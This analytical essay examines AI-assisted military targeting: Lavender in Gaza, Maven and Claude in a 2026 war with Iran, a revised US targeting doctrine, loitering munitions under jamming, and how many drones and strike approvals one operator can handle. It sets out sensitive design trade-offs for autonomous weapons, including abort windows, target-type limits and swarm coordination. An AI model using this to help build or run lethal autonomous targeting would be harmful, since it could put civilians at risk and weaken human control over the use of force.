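Much of the public debate about such software in combat goes back to Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It concerned Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which marks buildings. (The Cove lists "Habsora" as a further system, but that is Gospel's Hebrew name.)

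According to widely cited reports, Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 10 per cent of them wrongly, and officers approved each recommendation after about 20 seconds. If these figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and rejected the published figures as "baseless in fact".

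Later discussion has not settled the numbers. The Cove still treated them as disputed in 2026, and Just Security, writing on military AI and civilian protection, again relied on reporting when it described operators who treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. Most of what is new concerns procedure. The Cove contends that a force using such lists on a large scale needs a written standard for approving them, regardless of whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, or whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

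That is right about the need for a standard, but the numbers do matter. In The Cove's comparison, the higher figures give 3,700 people (10 per cent of 37,000) and the lower figures give 37 (1 per cent of 3,700). To rebut the higher estimate, a force could have outside reviewers examine its approval times and a random sample of its targets.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war against Iran

American officials have confirmed more about their own use of AI in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed is authentic, that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Stanley also told a Palantir conference that Maven identified the units best placed to strike and generated plans for them. RTÉ reported that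 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war, said people would always make the final decisions, but that AI could reduce work that took hours or even days to seconds.

The pace was highest at the start. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it believes was possible before Maven. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the White House, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The figure of 1,000 a day that Jean-Marc Rickli gave AFP therefore describes only the peak. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war and could have spent weeks reviewing them.

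It is also hard to say how much of the pace was due to Maven, because the pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and on the state of the enemy's air defences. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI "seemingly" made it possible. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor asked. The official totals of attacks don't include how many proposals people rejected or how many of the approved ones were mistakes.

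Maven also included Anthropic's large language model Claude, which Palantir had connected to it in late 2024. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This does not establish that Claude found the targets. CSIS describes language models as a layer on top of the vision software that answers analysts' questions, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps to suggest courses of action. According to Infotechzy (2026), a defence official described how people might check a chatbot's recommendations but would not confirm that the military was working this way. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Whatever users learned about Claude's typical errors may not hold for its successor, even if the interface looks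 the same.

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Accounts of AI's role conflict. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. The building had then gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed human error.

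Both accounts could be true. If nobody updated the map, the first mistake was human, and software that merged the map with other data would have passed the mistake on. An officer who then checked the proposal against the same map would have found no discrepancy. Only a source independent of the map, such as recent pictures of children in the yard, could have exposed the error. The same problem can occur when people compile a target list by hand, but software can send an old record through all the later steps in minutes, and automation bias may make reviewers less inclined to question it.

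### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In all these cases the software proposes and a person approves, but the Pentagon may now be preparing for a different arrangement. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to the summary of that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a person begins each action under the existing procedure, whereas the new text envisages systems in which AI could begin some steps under a person's supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

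Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will monitor strikes that AI has initiated. That reading goes further than the quotation, because "actions" could refer to almost anything in the targeting cycle. If software sends a second drone to look at the truck again, the commander loses little and may get better information. But if it orders the attack and an officer can only veto it, the officer has moved from in the loop to on the loop for the decision that matters most.

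Many arrangements are possible between these two cases. Software might notice the truck, keep a camera on it, choose an aircraft and prepare the order before anyone has asked about trucks. A person would still have to approve the attack, but they would have had no reason of their own to be interested in that vehicle, and to refuse they would have to stop a nearly complete plan. The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June, seems to work this way. Defense One (2026) reported that its AI agents continuously scan intelligence feeds and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". The Pentagon says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

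A defence official gave Bloomberg the same assurance about the department's AI tools in general, but it covers only current tools and does not settle what the doctrine would permit. A Joint Staff representative said the revision took several years' work and drew on lessons from past operations. The text reportedly also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and includes material on reducing civilian harm.

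The Air Force released its own revised targeting doctrine on 1 May. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists changes taken from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, as well as new requirements on civilian harm, but its summary does not mention AI. Perhaps the joint publication's passage on AI describes a future its drafters expect and does not yet require anyone to act.

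At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Until the Pentagon publishes the doctrine, a legal adviser will have to ask which actions each system can begin without a request, and whether the next step waits until a person has answered.

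## Loitering munitions: what the operator decides between launch and impact

A munition in the air cannot wait long for an operator's decision, because its battery runs down, an enemy may jam its radio link, and only seconds remain before impact once it begins to dive. Its designers therefore have to settle beforehand which decisions need an operator and what the munition does when the operator cannot respond.

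### One flight in three designs

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to look for the military truck. It flies to the area and searches until something appears on its camera (detection). A person or the software then settles on that object as the target (selection), and the munition dives. For part of the dive an abort is still possible. Who decides at each stage depends on the design:

| Stage | Piloted throughout | Locked on by the operator, then self-guided | Self-selecting within a set area |
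| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | The crew | The crew | The crew, who also set the area, the time and the target types |
| Search | The operator steers | The operator steers or sets a route | Software |
| Detection | The operator, watching video | The operator, often with software that marks objects | Software |
| Selection | The operator | The operator, who marks the object on a screen | Software |
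| Dive | The operator steers until impact | Software follows the marked object | Software |
| Abort | The operator, while the link works | The operator, while the link works | A supervisor, if there is one and the link works |

A pilot steers the drone by video until the screen goes blank, and can turn it away if a bus pulls up beside the target truck. If the link fails, nobody is steering and the drone will probably miss.

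With a lock-on design, the operator marks the truck and software steers the munition to it. The operator makes the same decision as the pilot, but earlier. The software may then switch from the truck to a bus that passes in front of it. Under the US directive, the weapon would still be semi-autonomous even if it hit the bus, because nobody designed it to switch targets.

In the self-selecting design, the crew decides that any military truck in a certain area during a certain period is a target, and the software, rather than a person, chooses which truck to attack. The launch is then effectively the decision to attack. The crew therefore needs to know who will be on the road for as long as the munition stays in the air, whereas a pilot can take off with only a rough idea and then look.

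### The abort window

The power to abort is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. Suppose a munition's dive lasts 20 seconds, and it must receive an abort command at least 4 seconds before impact to have room to pull away. If it takes a total of 2 seconds for the picture to reach the operator and the command to travel back, the operator has 20 − 4 − 2 = 14 seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and press the button.

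Now let the link fail 10 seconds before impact. The command has to arrive before the failure, so the 10 seconds replace the 4, and the window shrinks to 20 − 10 − 2 = 8 seconds. As a formula:

*abort window = length of dive − the larger of (last safe abort, link failure) − delay*

Both times in the brackets count back from impact. If the link fails 3 seconds before impact, the operator loses nothing because the window has already closed, but if it fails 18 seconds before impact, there is no window at all. The operator does not know when the link will fail, so cannot plan to finish checking within the first 8 seconds.

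The full 14 seconds are also useful only if the problem is visible when the dive begins. If the bus comes round the corner 9 seconds before impact, an operator with a working link has 9 − 4 − 2 = 3 seconds. That may be enough for someone watching one screen and expecting trouble. If the link failed a second before the bus appeared, the operator never sees it.

The same 14 seconds are less useful to someone supervising a self-selecting munition, who may first see the truck when the dive begins and then has to work out what it is, whether it is a lawful target and who is nearby. An operator who marked the truck has already studied it and only has to notice changes. For either design, the useful figures are those measured in flights under jamming. It also matters where the munition goes after an abort, since it still carries its explosive and has to come down somewhere.

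### Where real munitions fall

Israel's Harpy, one of the oldest loitering munitions, selects its own targets. It can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль*, 2026). The crew chooses an area and a kind of target, and the munition homes in on the radar's signal. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of a military air-defence radar, so the target type is narrow, but the signal doesn't reveal who is near the antenna. Harop, a later Israeli design, adds a camera and a data link, which let an operator choose the target and call off the attack.

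Operators flew the early Switchblade 600, a lock-on design, by hand until the final dive. The smaller Switchblade 300 can fly to a target under an operator's remote guidance or with its own navigation, according to Popular Science's *Watch a team of robots launch and target a missile*. That navigation guides the munition to a place but does not select what it hits. In the exercise the magazine describes, an uncrewed Royal Navy boat launched the Switchblade after a separate drone, a Puma, had found the target. The Switchblade's short flight leaves little time for searching, so most of the judgement has to come before launch.

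An operator normally picks the Lancet's target from video, though some reports describe later versions of the Russian drone that can stay locked on a target by themselves. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, that drone belongs in the same category as the Harpy. Its task is much harder, though, because the Harpy homes in on radar emissions, while software that looks for vehicles has to tell a military truck from a civilian one by its appearance.

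Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance mostly belong in the middle column. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI assisted with only some functions of Ukrainian drones, such as recognising targets, tracking them and navigating the last stretch. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal. Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy, and CSIS observed that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", so an announcement of a new autonomous Ukrainian drone may describe a remotely piloted one.

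Some munitions can move from one category to another, as Anduril's Altius can when its users change the settings. This was already the worry in 2023, when the political scientists Bode and Watts examined how loitering munitions had developed since the 1980s in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They used a sample of 24 munitions, described in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode 2023). In a post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argued that munitions already used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine were setting bad precedents for human control, at a time when many people assumed that autonomous weapons would cause problems only in the near or medium term. They also argued that states needed binding rules.

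Their evidence was mainly about what the munitions could do. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, which cites their work, states that people usually approve the attacks, but that the munitions appear to have the potential to use force without human approval. By 2026 there were also specific claims that drones had chosen their own targets in combat. They concern the V2U, a Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and a one-off Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. Each claim comes from people with a stake in it, namely Ukrainian officials for the Russian drones and the manufacturer for the test.

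### Why jamming moves decisions to the munition

The link between the operator and the munition is often poorest near the end of the flight, when the operator most needs to see the target. The operator may be many kilometres away, while the defender can put a jammer beside the target, so the munition receives a weaker signal from the operator and stronger jamming as it approaches. Flying low makes the link worse because hills and buildings block the signal.

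A designer can program the munition to abort its attack when the link fails, by landing, crashing in a safe place or flying home. This keeps the decision with people, but anyone with a jammer can then defeat the weapon. If the munition instead continues to a target that the operator has marked, jamming stops the operator from aborting the attack, but the operator has still chosen the target. If it searches for a target of its own, the operator can neither abort the attack nor choose the target. Manufacturers tend to describe both of the last two designs as "resistant to jamming", which hides whether a person chose the target, the difference that matters most to a legal adviser.

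Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, mostly used the second approach. Operators selected the final target groups, and Just Security notes that each drone could then continue without a signal and detonate by itself on impact. If the link failed just after an operator selected a row of parked bombers, the software would still have to fly the drone and perhaps choose which bomber to hit, but a person would already have chosen the row as the target.

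This arrangement suits airfields unusually well. Parked bombers stay where they are, planners can study them on satellite images for weeks, and civilians rarely walk between them, so a decision that is a minute old is probably still a good one. A truck on a road may stop outside a school within that minute, so relying on the same software under the same jamming can be reckless in a town.

The Spiderweb drones carried software that could prioritise targets, but this does not establish how many of them lost their link, or whether the software ever picked an aircraft that an operator had not already chosen. Answering these questions would require flight records or operators' accounts of individual drones.

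Jamming does not make autonomy unavoidable, because an operator can control a drone by cable instead of radio. Russia flies drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the commands. According to Resilience Media, the Ukrainian start-up Huless thinks software is the better long-term answer because fibre is expensive and heavy and limits the payload. Huless has an interest in the comparison because it develops such software, but the drawbacks are real, and a cable would hardly have been practical for Spiderweb. Still, a cable lets the operator see the target and abort until very late in the dive. A force that says jamming forced it to hand over the decision should be able to explain why a cable would not have worked.

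### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

The military argument for terminal guidance is that more drones hit what the operator chose. This could also help civilians, because every drone that misses comes down with its explosive somewhere nobody chose. If half of all drones hit instead of a quarter, a crew would on average need two drones to hit a target instead of four, and one would miss instead of three.

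Those numbers are only an example. Good measurements are scarce, and much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell the software. Army Recognition relays an account from Auterion, which makes guidance software for drones, of a US Marine Corps event at Twentynine Palms, California. Marines carried out three precision strikes there after only minutes of instruction. This suggests that the equipment is easy to learn, but it is weak evidence about hit rates. Even if the Marines launched only three munitions and all three hit, a weapon with a true hit rate of 37 per cent would do as well about one time in twenty. The account also does not compare these results with those of the same Marines steering by hand.

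*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes recognition software for drones, reports that the company's software placed targets to within one or two metres of their true position in field tests. But a drone that locates a vehicle this accurately can still be wrong about what kind of vehicle it is.

A useful trial would give the same crews the same targets, randomly switch the guidance on or off for each flight, and run the jammers throughout. It would count every launch, including drones lost on the way, and record hits on the selected object separately from hits on anything else, because a strike on the wrong truck looks like a success on video. A good pilot might do about as well as the software without jamming but may hardly hit at all under heavy jamming, so the size of the benefit depends on the jamming, which a sales demonstration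 can leave out.

### Limits on area, time and target type

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone, the ALMA, had picked its own target and struck it. The trial took place in January at a test site in Karlskoga. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) describes the ALMA as a BAE Systems Bofors project to build cheap autonomous attack drones. Scaleout supplied the software.

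People defined the mission and pressed the button to start it. A pilot was on standby but never had to step in. According to InternetUA, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The software therefore chose the target within an area that people had set.

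Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection and no operator in the loop, whereas InternetUA reports a continuous connection. If InternetUA is right, the standby pilot was on the loop and could presumably have stopped the attack. In that case, the trial showed that the software could choose a target without help, but it did not test what happens when nobody can reach the drone. BAE Systems' press release about the event did not mention the strike.

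When nobody approves the individual target, the limits that people set before launch have to replace that approval. The simplest limit is a boundary on a map, which can exclude a town or a hospital. It works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation too. A time limit matters because the crew's knowledge of the area goes out of date. If the drone is still searching at eight o'clock, a road that was empty at dawn may have a school bus on it.

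A limit on target type is only as reliable as the software's ability to tell the types apart. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one, and 100 civilian trucks cross the area every hour. A drone that searches for half an hour sees 50 of them and makes 0.25 mistakes on average, while one that searches for two hours sees 200 and makes one. If there are also two military trucks in the area and the software recognises both, about one marked vehicle in nine is civilian after half an hour, and one in three after two hours. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, but by allowing a longer search the crew exposes it to four times as many civilian trucks. A closed test range presumably has no civilian traffic, so a trial there would reveal little about this risk.

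Scaleout lists missile launcher vehicles, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the targets in the Swedish trial. The drone attacked an armoured engineering vehicle, which is none of these. It may have stood in for one of them, which would be normal at a demonstration. If it did not, the drone attacked something outside its target list, and an accurate hit would make that error worse.

According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the software ranks and selects targets by mission requirements and by what the drone observes on the way. If a higher-ranked target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without the operator's approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the US directive. The drone can also lose sight of a vehicle, fly to its last known position and resume the attack if it finds the vehicle again. The vehicle it finds is almost certainly the same one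 after a few seconds behind a tree, but after ten minutes in a village it may well be another of the same type. It would therefore be sensible to limit how long after losing sight of a target the drone may resume the attack, in addition to the limits on area and total flight time.

Recognition software also changes between missions. 24 Канал reports that developers can adapt a model trained in the desert for use in a city within a day. Scaleout's system can send new versions to whole groups of drones without manual installation. Fresh data probably reduces mistakes, particularly after the enemy changes its camouflage. But a lawyer who approved an earlier version has not examined the new one, which may identify a slightly different set of objects as the "command vehicle" named in the orders.

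### Libya: a drone without a link

The best-known claim that a loitering munition chose its own human targets concerns the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya. According to Just Security's account of the 2021 UN report, government forces used the drone without a data link against supply convoys and retreating fighters. STM, the manufacturer, denies that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator is supposed to carry out its precision strikes in full.

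A missing data connection does not prove that the drone selected the target, because an operator could have marked the first truck in a convoy before losing the link. The software would then only have finished an attack that a person had begun. To establish that the drone made the selection, investigators would have to show that nobody had chosen the target before the connection ended. A flight record, the crew's orders or the software from a recovered drone might settle this.

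STM's statement does not settle the question either. It describes how the company intends people to use the drone, but soldiers do not always use weapons as intended. STM also has commercial reasons to deny the charge. The Kargu-2 may have selected targets in Libya, but nobody has publicly proved that it did.

### Zaporizhzhia: software in the wreckage

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better because investigators had the wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone of a different model from the V2U, flew towards a petrol station in the city, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Nearly all the coverage derives from one New York Times investigation of 24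 August, so the many reports are not independent confirmation.

Specialists examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas that had attacked the city, according to Lrytas' *Visiškai autonominis Rusijos DI dronas su „Nvidia“ moduliu Ukrainoje nužudė tris civilius* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software, so they could read what the software was built to look for. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that forensic analysis showed the drone had no link to an operator during the flight.

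The computer by itself proves little. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get one through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The Swedish drone carried a model from the same family, and a computer like this could just as well follow a target that an operator had marked. The readable code is much stronger evidence of what the drone could do. The code and the missing link together make it likely that no person approved the final target. The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, but their conclusions rest on objects that outside experts could inspect.

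It is less clear how much the software decided. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and wreckage specialists who say that operators directed the drone to a specific place. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and concludes that they selected a category of target rather than a victim. If the operators chose this one station and the software only had to find its tanks, the tanks are arguably a specific target group, and the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive even though nobody could call it back. If they gave it an area and told it to look for fuel tanks, the directive would class it as autonomous. Under the Red Cross's definition it was autonomous either way, because its sensors matched an object to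 a general profile and nobody intervened.

The choice of target may not have caused the deaths. The drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks, so the immediate failure was in its flying. A pilot might have seen the building and steered round it, or noticed the people sheltering nearby and turned away. But pilots crash drones into buildings too, especially under jamming. The New York Times investigation, published in Spanish as El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), reports that some experts consider such weapons safer than ones with people involved, while the Red Cross strongly opposes them. One crash cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that limits on area and target type do not protect people in the drone's path to the target.

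Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that after a jammed mission nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted. That is often true, since the munition destroys itself and may never have transmitted its images. But the Zaporizhzhia wreckage contained readable code, and a force could design its drones to keep a record and transmit it whenever a link was available. The Swedish software already shares its detections this way.

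The Guardian reported on 12 September 2026 that, according to the AI company Anthropic, Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze attack drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites that report in connection with the three deaths. Anthropic's statement concerns how the developers wrote the software. An AI model that helps someone write code is different from the recognition software that runs on the drone, and a programmer could use the same help to build a lock-on system that leaves the choice of target to an operator. Linking the developers to the drone at the petrol station would require comparing their code with the code from the wreckage. Investigators have at least the code from the wreckage, because the Russian programmers left it unencrypted.

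## Drone swarms: how many aircraft and approvals one person can handle

A crew that launches one loitering munition has one flight to follow and at most one attack to approve. If the crew sends thirty drones to search the same roads for military trucks, no one person can steer every aircraft or watch all thirty videos. The swarm's operator instead sets a goal (find the trucks), an area and limits, such as a no-go zone around a village. Software assigns drones to roads, replaces any drone whose battery is low, and keeps the aircraft from colliding.

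The operator gives fewer, broader orders. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator draws on a touchscreen and the vehicles spread out to match the drawing. In a related design, from *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks regions of interest and the swarm divides up the exploration, so nobody has to manage each vehicle constantly. This works well for a search, but neither a drawing nor a marked region determines which vehicle will be on a particular street five minutes later. If the vehicles are armed, the operator may not know which one is about to attack unless the software reports it.

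### Who divides the work among the drones

A computer at the command post can assign every task, one drone can lead and pass tasks to the others, or the drones can settle the division among themselves by exchanging information. The choice affects what the operator can see and stop:

| | Central | Leader-based | Distributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assigns tasks | A computer at the command post | The leading drone | The drones together |
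| What the operator sees | The whole plan, as of each drone's last report | What the leader reports | What the drones pass on, which may be only part of the plan |
| How a stop order travels | From the command post to each drone | Through the leader | From drone to drone |
| If a link fails | The drone that loses contact follows its last instructions | The followers need a new leader | The others can carry on, including with an attack |

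Real systems mix these features. Two teams built large swarms for OFFSET, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA that held its last field exercise in 2021. The team led by Raytheon BBN used a central dispatcher, a program that turned the operator's commands into instructions for suitable vehicles. Its system sent all messages through a fixed radio station. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman team's system, in which the vehicles relayed messages for each other. According to the paper, two neighbouring drones in the Raytheon system could not communicate unless both could reach the station, which made collisions more likely.

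A relay network also gives a stop order more than one route to a drone behind a building. The operator needs a command that cancels the attack on a target, whichever drone is assigned to it. Drones in the Raytheon system could automatically take over each other's tasks when a battery ran low. If an armed swarm works this way and the operator recalls the drone that is about to attack a truck, the software may send another. The Raytheon display let the operator end a whole task. A reviewer should ask to see such a command work while several drones are out of contact.

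### Fan-out: how many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. The basic idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* and depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up.

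*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it searches, the operator has time to help four other drones, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

That is the result for a perfect operator. As Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain, the formula assumes that drones ask for help one at a time, that the operator responds at once, and that the operator always turns to the drone that needs it. In practice two drones may need help together, or the operator may not notice that one is circling uselessly. A later version therefore adds the time that a drone spends waiting:

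*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With 30 seconds of waiting, the same operator can handle 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3 drones.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the operator's software. On average, drones waited 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention, and only 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone.

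The operators who struggled most had software that recommended schedule changes. They spent their spare moments improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough, but the same problem could plausibly occur with any display that prompts the operator to keep adjusting a plan.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that both formulas still overestimate how many robots one person can control. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can actually work alone from how long its operator believes it can. An operator who doesn't trust a drone will check it every minute even if it could fly safely for ten. The manufacturer can measure how long the drone can actually work alone without an operator, so a fan-out figure based only on that time is an upper limit.

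The formulas also treat each drone as a separate job. Taranta and colleagues note that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, and faster if the operator has to coordinate them by hand. Swarm software takes over the coordination. If it works, one order can move a hundred drones as easily as ten, and flying them no longer limits how many one person can handle.

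### When approvals are the tighter limit

Coordination software does not reduce the number of targets a person has to approve. Suppose each drone needs 10 seconds of help with its flight every 15 minutes. The first formula gives a fan-out of 900 ÷ 10 + 1 = 91. Now suppose each drone also finds a possible target every 15 minutes, and the operator reviews it for 20 seconds, the time officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's recommendations in Gaza. Thirty drones then produce two possible targets a minute, which take 40 seconds to review, so approvals alone take up 67 per cent of the operator's time.

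Sixty drones produce four candidate targets a minute, but the operator can review only three, so the queue grows by one every minute. After 15 minutes, 15 candidates are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes for review. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in that time, so the operator would be approving an attack based on an old picture.

The queue becomes a problem well before 60 drones. The limit at which one person can just keep up is 45, but only if candidates arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the long-run averages are:

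| Drones | Candidates per minute | Share of time spent on reviews | Average wait before review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2.0 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 40 | 2.7 | 89% | 80 seconds |
| 44 | 2.9 | 98% | More than 7 minutes |
| 60 | 4.0 | More than one person can do | Keeps growing |

Adding four drones to a group of 40 thus makes the wait more than five times as long. Several earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that people's performance drops significantly once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, this operator should handle at most 31 drones, even with no other duties.

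Candidates also tend to arrive in groups, because military vehicles travel together. If the swarm finds a column of 12 trucks, the last one waits 3 minutes and 40 seconds, even if the operator was idle beforehand. The averages in the table would not show this, so a trial should also report the longest waits.

These figures depend on the recognition software. If it marks every tractor as a possible military truck, each drone may flag a target every five minutes instead of every fifteen, and the limit falls from 45 drones to 15. The force can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more real targets. A manufacturer who promises that one operator can handle a given number of drones should also state how many possible targets each drone flagged per hour in testing, and over what terrain.

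The number of drones usually changes during a mission, as some crash and others arrive to replace them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocking drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished. Viewers tended to find the task harder when the previous clip had shown slightly more drones than when it had shown the same number. They were less accurate when the number had risen by eight or more since the previous clip. The task differs greatly from approving attacks, but the results suggest that reinforcements should join in small groups and that an operator may need a pause after losses. Hunt and colleagues also note that the number of drones one person can manage varies so much with the task and the interface that a universal figure is impractical.

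### One commander and a hundred robots

OFFSET's last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The small commercial drones it used are now old, but researchers measured the operator's workload as well as the number of aircraft. According to Taranta and colleagues, one user of Northrop Grumman's system controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. An earlier project had needed two people for 50 drones.

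The workload measurements come from the Raytheon team. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. The swarm's commander wore a virtual-reality headset, saw the town as a model, and ordered tasks such as surveying a building. The dispatcher then picked suitable vehicles nearby. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chooses a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. On the main days, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and on most of those days some simulated ones too.

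Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate their workload every few seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2 per cent were overload. At five seconds each, that is about half an hour over all the recorded shifts.

Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system since 2017. An ordinary soldier might have found it much harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of another job, in which one person supervises a single drone. This is a serious gap because the commander's work consists largely of looking. Other people also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching for safety, running the dispatcher and saying what to search.

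The exercise also left out the hardest part of approving an attack. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. A drone's camera read the tag and software looked up its meaning, so nobody had to judge from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software could add to the workload through its mistakes and confidence scores, and they expect that live video would add to it. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and vehicles kept losing contact, but someone who has to approve attacks can hardly do without pictures. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred searching vehicles, but it provides very little evidence of how many attacks that person could approve.

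It is more informative about what happens when the automation fails. The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, during a network failure, while the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when forced to pick vehicles one by one because the automated dispatcher was mixing real and simulated drones. A wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. On another occasion, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and the commander described the team as "flying blind".

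A crew that can manage a hundred drones in good conditions may therefore be unable to manage thirty once the software stops working, and an enemy can cause this at a critical moment by jamming the network. Staffing plans should be based on how many drones a crew can manage in poor conditions.

### Group sizes in 2025 and 2026

Swarms in combat have been much smaller than those in exercises. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using software from Swarmer, usually with three drones, and that other units sometimes used it with up to eight. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Such a mission took three people instead of nine, which helps an army short of soldiers, but a three-drone swarm still needed one person per drone.

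In January 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If each drone proposed a target every 15 minutes, the soldier would receive about 13 candidates a minute and have four and a half seconds for each. Keeping to 20-second reviews and the 70 per cent limit would take seven people. One soldier may well have supervised that many drones in flight, since OFFSET had come close to that number just over four years earlier, but could not have properly reviewed so many targets.

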